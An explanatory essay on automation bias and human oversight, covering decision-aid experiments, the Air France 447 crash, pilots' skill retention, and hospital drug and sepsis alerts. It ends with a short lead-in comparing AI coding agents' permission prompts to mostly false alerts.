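In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to diagnose its faults. They clicked on each reading to see it, and the researchers recorded which ones they opened, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had done.

In the first experiment, 42 engineering students diagnosed faults with an aid and 14 did so without one. While the aid worked properly, it raised the share of correct diagnoses from 81–86% to about 100%. When it gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

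Seven of the 18 had not opened all the necessary readings, which fits Skitka's explanation. The other 11 had opened them all. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, as one would expect if they had noticed something odd. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis went through the readings at their normal pace.

To find out what such people had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and they had reached the error by three routes:

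- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was in fact much too low.
- One correctly reported the readings that contradicted the aid, and had followed it anyway without being able to give a clear reason.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is. The four who misreported the readings may instead have read them correctly and later misremembered them to fit the diagnosis. Generally poor memory is a less likely explanation, because 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall everything they had checked. The results support Skitka's view that people seldom discount evidence they have understood, but give less support to her hope that making evidence conspicuous would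 be enough, because people can look directly at a reading without taking it in.

An organisation that monitors its reviewers may have a log showing that a doctor opened every image before accepting a program's diagnosis, but the log can't show that the doctor examined them. Time spent is a somewhat better sign, but only when compared with the same person's usual pace. A designer could also ask the user to enter the decisive reading before accepting the advice, which would at least expose the first two routes, though these experiments did not test that.

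Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. In the groups that worked longest, the early failure sharply reduced trust, which then recovered slowly as the aid kept being right. Students who had seen the early failure kept checking as trust recovered, opening about 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others. Every student had received a general warning, so a few realistic failures during training look more useful than such a warning.

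It is less clear whether having the machine do less prevents commission errors. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended what to do about it, and one that carried out the repair once the student agreed. Students accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three, although those with the most automated aid skipped more of the most laborious checks. With 14 students per aid, only a large difference would have shown up. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots given wrong information performed worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action.

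### Checking an AI's figures

People make the same errors in office work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a suggested figure directly above its source table, and the worker had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors, and they scored the last seven screens, four of which had a wrong figure.

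The workers' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for classifying emissions. The evidence against the wrong figure was on the screen every time, but many workers apparently could not interpret it. No group did the task without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors workers missed because they relied on the AI and how many because the tables were difficult.

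Half the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the workers who only had to flag errors, which Beck and colleagues attribute to the extra effort. As a result, they missed more errors but overturned fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another correct them, which would make sense wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

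About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference.

It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which seems to contradict Manzey and colleagues' finding about early failures. Feedback probably explains the discrepancy. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students found out that the aid had misled them. A worker who accepted a wrong emissions figure moved on to the next table without learning of the error. If so, exposing users to a program's mistakes during training is not enough unless somebody points the mistakes out.

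### Do trained people do better?

Students and online workers have little at stake in such tasks, and may behave differently from professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that had found automation bias and four that had not. In all four that had not, the participants were experts working in their own field. Where experts in a realistic task did show the bias, it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

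Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Answering first may in itself make people less inclined to follow advice.

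Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to show that the advice was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The cadets' military and AI training may explain this, but they were also much better at recognising the aircraft. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they scored 77%, while the public scored 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. As with the emissions tables, evidence shown beside a recommendation protects users from wrong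 advice only if they can interpret it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds. That would be severe under-reliance, but the figure is probably misleading. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

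The participants also read how well tested the source of the advice was. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible, but it couldn't help the cadets here because the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. A designer who displays a program's test record beside its recommendations should expect trained users to act on it, and should make sure the record applies to the kind of case on the screen.

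## Pilots who must take over from the autopilot

The students in Skitka's experiment tracked a target by hand while an aid advised them, but on a long airline flight the autopilot steers and the pilots may hardly touch the controls for hours. If the autopilot stops, often because something else has already gone wrong, they have to start flying at once. Researchers call a person "out of the loop" if they have lost track of a process while a machine controlled it.

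On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which lay on the seabed for almost two years. (BEA is the French agency that investigates air accidents.)

### The loss of flight 447

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. While the captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The measured speeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover,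 the pilot has to lower the nose.

The aircraft was still flying normally. BEA expected a crew in this position to hold it steady and then find the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to descend, and he partly lowered the nose. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

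The original fault lasted only about a minute. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. The crew therefore had correct speeds again before the captain returned, but he didn't identify the stall either.

The stall warning, a synthetic voice and a cricket sound, lasted 54 seconds without a break, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. BEA could only infer why. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the disconnection, so they may not have noticed the warning. The stall warning had also sounded briefly at the start, which may have made it seem false. The co-pilot who was flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, since a message on the screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The aircraft was also shaking. He had learned in training to associate shaking with both stalling and excessive speed, although an A330 shakes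 in this way only when it is close to a stall.

He may also have been following a recommendation. The flight director is a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot how to steer. The bars disappeared when the speeds became unreliable, but they came back several times without any action by the crew. Just before the continuous stall warning, they returned in a mode that guided the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thought that the co-pilot probably tried to follow the bars, and that he probably found the stall warning less believable because they agreed with what he was doing. The procedure that the crew never started includes switching the flight director off.

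The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. It was probably too late to save the aircraft by then, but the captain was trying to understand the situation from an alarm that kept starting and stopping.

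### Did automation cause the crash?

Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, and they had expected the warning and prepared their response in advance. BEA's evidence therefore only partly supports the popular explanation that automation caused the crash by making the pilots forget how to fly. They seem more likely never to have learned the necessary skill than to have lost it. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly, but nobody had measured whether these two had got worse.

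Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without losing control. BEA found that they too had failed to apply the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft still stayed close to the intended path, so an autopilot disconnection was not enough to cause a crash, even when the crew misunderstood what was happening. This flight was different because of the long pull on the controls, which BEA could not fully explain.

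Automation did contribute in another way, because the computers detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no message to the crew about it. The pilots saw a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and had to work out the cause. This fits Norman's complaint about poor feedback at least as well as Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. The accident also differs from the failures in the gauge-monitoring experiments, because a loud warning signalled that the autopilot had disconnected and the co-pilot took control within seconds, although he did not understand the situation.

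### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator to find out what happens to pilots' skills after years with automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but did not offer advice or point out problems.

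The first test measured how well pilots flew by hand. Each pilot flew a programmed route with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director, and then by hand without it. They mostly kept to the route. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The clearest problem came after an abandoned landing, when a pilot has to do many things quickly. The results table shows speed errors in 38% of cases without the flight director and 6% with it, although the paper's text reverses the comparison.

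Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. They had all learned this skill thoroughly but no longer practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
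| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others could generally still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an assigned altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. One failure made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, much as on flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which on a 747 shakes the control column. Half the pilots set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, a response that the crew of flight 447 never sustained. But the 747 pilots knew they were in a simulator, and they could feel the warning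 through the control column.

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control survives long use of automation fairly well, while the thinking needed to navigate and diagnose faults does not. Each pilot took the test only once, so the study didn't measure how much anyone had declined. An older experiment they describe, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), did measure this and found that after four months without flying, people who had learned instrument flying well kept most of their hand control but lost much of their memory for procedures. Bainbridge had expected fine manual control to deteriorate, but these results suggest that the operator's knowledge is more at risk.

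Attention may explain why some pilots did worse than others. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight. Pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76). Perhaps pilots keep their skills by following what the computer is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots and a single session, and the same result could appear because less able pilots are less attentive.

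### What kind of practice helps

The BEA recommended that the European regulator require regular exercises in flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. Flying many hours is a poor substitute for such exercises. Regulations described by Casner and colleagues limit how long a pilot may go without flying; for flight on instruments, the limit is six months. The pilots in their study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year but had done none of their navigation by beacon.

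Pilots can also choose practice that leaves out skills they need. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two of them also switched off the flight director. The other nine practised moving the controls by following the flight director's guidance. Casner and colleagues recommend more flying without the flight director. They also recommend separate practice in navigation and diagnosis, which may need only a desktop simulator.

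Practising one version of a failure may not prepare a pilot for another. All three pilots of flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–09 training season. In that exercise the speeds disagreed but no failure messages appeared, whereas in the real event messages filled the screen and the crew did not connect them with the procedure. The 747 pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments also handled the failures no better than the others, but this is weak evidence against practice because the groups were tiny and the pilots reported their own training. These results are a better argument for varying the failures and introducing them without notice, so that pilots practise being surprised.

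### Does more automation make taking over harder?

If people lose their grasp of a task when a machine does it, they should be less prepared to take over when the machine does more. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They predict that a higher degree of automation will improve performance while the machine works and harm it when the machine fails.

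Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by how much the machine did and calculated whether people's results rose or fell with the rank. The resulting score ranges from 1, if more automation always went with better results, to −1, if it always went with worse ones.

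Normal performance improved with more automation (average score 0.51). When the machine stopped and people had to do the task by hand, performance was worse with more automation (average −0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall (−0.29). These scores show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so they don't show whether the losses outweighed the gains.

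The most important finding for recommendations came from six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose an action. When the machine chose, people tended to perform better in normal operation (a score of 0.68) but worse when they had to take over (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation. But the score for taking over is based on only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group. In one of them, the life-support simulation, adding recommended repairs made little difference to how often students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Having the machine choose may therefore affect people's ability to work without it more than their ability to spot its mistakes.

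Most of the experiments used students and simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, more automation increased their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also found neither the expected reduction in workload nor the expected harm when something failed.

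Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had simulated the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the power station failed to close while the computer support went on working. Better support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the support itself breaks down. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a difference. The study also had no measure of normal performance.

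The objection about the valve is convincing, so the experiment leaves the central prediction largely untested. It still shows that experienced crews can work with more automation without an obvious loss of understanding. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the crews' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, but such ratings deserve little weight. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley cites a review of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to objective measures of it.

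Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and behave too unpredictably for researchers to deduce performance from laboratory results. They kept that conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they added that too narrow a definition of failure limits what models of human performance can explain. On Flight 447, for example, the probes failed, but the autopilot disconnected and the flight director came back, both as designed, so a definition that counted only broken automation would miss much of what went wrong. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) similarly argues that researchers should concentrate on how a cockpit conveys what the automation is doing, including in accidents where the automation worked as designed.

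Endsley makes a broader claim, which she calls the automation conundrum, that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to and be able to take over. She attributes this to poor displays, lapses in monitoring and loss of mental engagement. The claim fits the 747 pilots' wandering thoughts, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people monitored about equally badly at both levels of constant reliability, and the nuclear crews understood more with more automation.

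### Giving information or naming an action

Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend supporting people's diagnosis of a situation rather than their decisions. They add that this reduces the cost of a failure but also reduces the benefit of the automation. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that naming an action, instead of only giving information, improves the result by an average of *G* when the machine works and worsens it by *L* when it fails. If *q* is the share of occasions on which it fails, naming the action is better when

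(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*

or, rearranged, when *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If a failure costs 99 times as much as a success gains, the machine has to fail on fewer than 1% of occasions. The meta-analysis can't supply *G* or *L*, because it used ranks, so a designer has to measure both in the task at hand, including what people do after the recommendations stop.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids meant to support a person's analysis often replace it. A program that names a diagnosis before the doctor has examined the evidence may do this, even though the doctor formally makes the decision. A designer who expects the doctor to work without the program one day has a reason to make it present findings before a diagnosis.

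Information helps people only if they can interpret it in time. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which might have revealed the stall directly. But the crew of flight 447 already had a stall warning and an altitude reading that was falling rapidly, and could not make sense of them. When an emergency has a well-understood remedy, as a stall does, an instruction to lower the nose could be more useful than another reading, provided the machine can detect the emergency reliably.

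People also struggle to judge which of two conflicting indications to believe. On flight 447, the co-pilot probably followed the flight director when he should have ignored it. In the 747 simulator, when one altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 pilots ignored the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. A general habit of trusting or distrusting the machine would not have prevented both errors. The pilots needed to know which readings each indication depended on and whether those readings were reliable.

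A program that makes recommendations can often check its own inputs. If they become unreliable, it should stop recommending and display the reason. The message "airspeed readings disagree" would have been more useful to the crew than a list of systems that had switched off. The program should also not resume without telling the user. On the A330, the pilots had to press a button to bring the autopilot back, but the flight director returned by itself, and BEA questioned whether it should. If users have to switch recommendations back on themselves, they lose a few seconds but have a reason to ask whether the fault has gone.

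## Hospital alerts that are usually false

Almost all the airline crews who heard a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings thought the warning was irrelevant. Hospital staff dismiss warnings every day, often rightly, because most of the alerts on their screens are false. Most alerts can be false even when the program that produces them is accurate.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

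Suppose 1% of patients have a dangerous condition, and a program tries to detect it. The program's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it doesn't flag, is also 90%. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, or 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, about 8%, are true.

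This share is the program's positive predictive value. It is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Before the alert, the odds that a patient has the condition are 1 to 99. The alert multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or nine, which gives 1 to 11. If half the patients had the condition, the same program's alerts would be right 90% of the time. A developer who tests a program on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients will see a much larger share of correct alerts than the staff of an ordinary ward. Overlooking this difference is the design mistake that Parasuraman and Riley linked to disuse.

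Most such programs calculate a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. The table shows how the results for the 10,000 patients change as the threshold moves, assuming that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow normal curves of equal width.

| Share of healthy patients flagged | Cases caught (of 100) | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 1,980 | 5% |
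| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 59 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% |

Raising the threshold from the second row to the third eliminates nine-tenths of a hospital's false alerts but misses 31 more patients. The lower threshold produces about 29 extra false alerts for each of those patients it finds. Accepting them is worthwhile if each takes a nurse a minute, but not if each leads to a night of unnecessary treatment. Only a program that separates the two groups better can reduce both kinds of error.

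### Drug-safety alerts

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer that warns them about allergies, interactions with other drugs and unsuitable doses. They can usually override a warning and give a reason, such as "will monitor". *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated a pooled override rate of about 80% for drug interaction alerts alone.

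Pharmacists or doctors usually judged whether an override was appropriate by checking the patient's record and comparing the decision with guidelines. They judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For interaction alerts the range was 0% to 95%, so the alerts and the reviewers' criteria probably differed as much as the doctors who overrode the alerts.

Override rates alone are a poor guide to which alerts to fix. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. The hospital could have dropped many of the allergy alerts, whereas doctors should have followed most of the kidney alerts they overrode. All five studies in the review that looked for harm linked inappropriate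 overrides to more adverse drug events.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there tested the model on their hospital's records and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

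Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given most of the flagged patients with sepsis antibiotics in good time. They had not promptly treated the other 183, about one for every 38 stays flagged.

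Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model judged this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment began.

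Staff had noticed how many alerts there were before the test appeared. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the university paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported that there were too many.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of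 Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local retraining at the Tufts hospitals near Boston.

| Where tested | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
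| Tufts | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Even the better version was wrong about 74% to 89% of the patients it flagged, largely because only 2% to 7% of patients in these tests had sepsis. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds, because the threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 at one of Wong and colleagues' sites and 37 at another.

The table counts each hospital visit once, but staff may see many alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the following 12 hours.

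The second version may also still depend partly on doctors' suspicions. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and when Dutta and colleagues used only the scores from before anyone had ordered one, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

### What silence is worth

An alarm also gives staff information when it stays quiet. False alarms are a reason for staff to respond less to its alerts, by answering them late or not at all. If the alarm misses problems, they have reason to rely less on its silence and keep checking patients it has not flagged.

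In the example of 10,000 patients, only 10 of the 8,920 people without an alert have the condition. Their risk is about 0.1%, compared with 1% for all patients, so staff can reasonably turn to other patients when no alert appears, even though they should doubt each alert that does. With the first Epic model, the lack of an alert was much less reassuring. At Michigan, 5.4% of the patients it did not flag had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so a missing alert gave a nurse little reason to relax.

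People don't keep the two responses entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students track a target while an automatic aid watched for faults. When the aid tended to miss faults, the students relied less on its silence. When it tended to give false alarms, they both responded less to its alarms and relied less on its silence, and their overall performance suffered more. Perhaps false alarms have wider effects because everyone notices them, while a person who isn't checking may never find out about a miss. That would fit the 1993 gauge experiment, where more frequent misses did not make people better at catching them.

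### Fatigue or good sense?

Hospitals usually blame overrides on alert fatigue, meaning that so many false or irrelevant alerts wear people down until they stop attending to any of them. As with the boy who cried wolf, they then ignore the true one. But it can be sensible to ignore an alert that is probably false. If acting on a true alert gains *B* and acting on a false one costs *C*, then acting pays when

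odds that the alert is true × *B* > *C*

When there are 11 false alerts for every true one, acting on an alert is worthwhile only if the benefit when it is true is more than 11 times the loss when it is false. For sepsis, a quick look at the patient's chart would easily meet that standard, but a course of strong antibiotics might not. A doctor could therefore be right to check every alert and treat few of the patients.

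Researchers have seldom separated the two explanations. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it did so by counting alerts. They argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when people override every type of alert at similar rates. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established starting level.

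Some evidence suggests that doctors use good sense when they override alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 drug alerts that doctors often overrode, and found that the alert was clinically relevant in only 7.3% of 382 cases. In the emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick, so they were not dismissing alerts blindly.

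Alerts can be overridden more often over time for reasons other than fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings that a patient's genes might make a painkiller unsuitable. Each additional alert was more likely to be overridden than the last. But the system repeated the warning when a patient renewed a prescription, and a doctor who knows the patient has tolerated the drug has less reason to change it.

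Overrides of kidney alerts are harder to excuse. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of these alerts, and reviewers approved only 29% of a sample of the overrides. Most of these prescribers are unlikely to have been worn out by alerts. In three years, 93% of them triggered at most 20 kidney alerts each, and prescribers across the whole system averaged about one alert of any kind every ten days, though some received more. Fatigue may have affected the other 7%, who overrode 90.5% of their kidney alerts, compared with 70% for the majority. The majority may have disagreed with the advice or not understood it, in which case a clearer explanation would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

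### Fewer, graded and better-timed alerts

Alerts can help patients even when many are false. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports a trial in which 45 wards at five hospitals introduced sepsis alerts in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. Staff were also more likely to test lactate and order fluids.

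Earlier trials had been less conclusive. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and estimated 16% lower odds of death with alerts, but the margin of error ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. Patients with alerts got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death. The two estimates are similar, so the seven trials may have been too small to show a real benefit.

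A hospital can also choose who sees an alert first. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER, an alternative to Epic's model that sent its alerts to emergency nurses. The nurses passed only about 55% of them on to doctors. The sepsis death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points after the system was introduced, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In a randomised trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a sepsis warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The pharmacist may have helped get the drug to the patient faster, so the trial doesn't show the effect of the warning alone.

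Another way to make alerts more useful is to grade them by risk, because a single threshold doesn't distinguish a borderline score from an extreme one. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which puts patients into four risk groups. A patient's estimated odds of sepsis are multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 2.1 or 8.3, depending on the group. If 10% of all patients had sepsis, the risks in the four groups would be about 1%, 5%, 19% and 48%. Staff could watch the third group more closely and examine the fourth at once.

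Clinicians also accept drug alerts more often when the system marks them as severe. But a hospital can raise its acceptance rate without helping any patients, just by deleting the alerts that people ignored. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts, and only five measured what happened to patients.

Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a while, but this can hide alerts that come closer to the emergency. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden of Epic's second version, while noting that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC at Tufts fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alert, and the mute hid the later ones that came when sepsis was near. Ending the mute as soon as a patient's score rose sharply might avoid this,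 though neither study tested it. A mute of about a year looks safer for the painkiller warnings, because nothing urgent is likely to change between prescriptions.

### AI agents that ask permission

The same problem has appeared with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user in steps such as editing files and running commands. Some of these steps could delete or leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, originally dealt with this by asking the user to approve each file change and command. Nearly all the requests were for harmless actions, so each one was in effect an alert that was very unlikely to be true.

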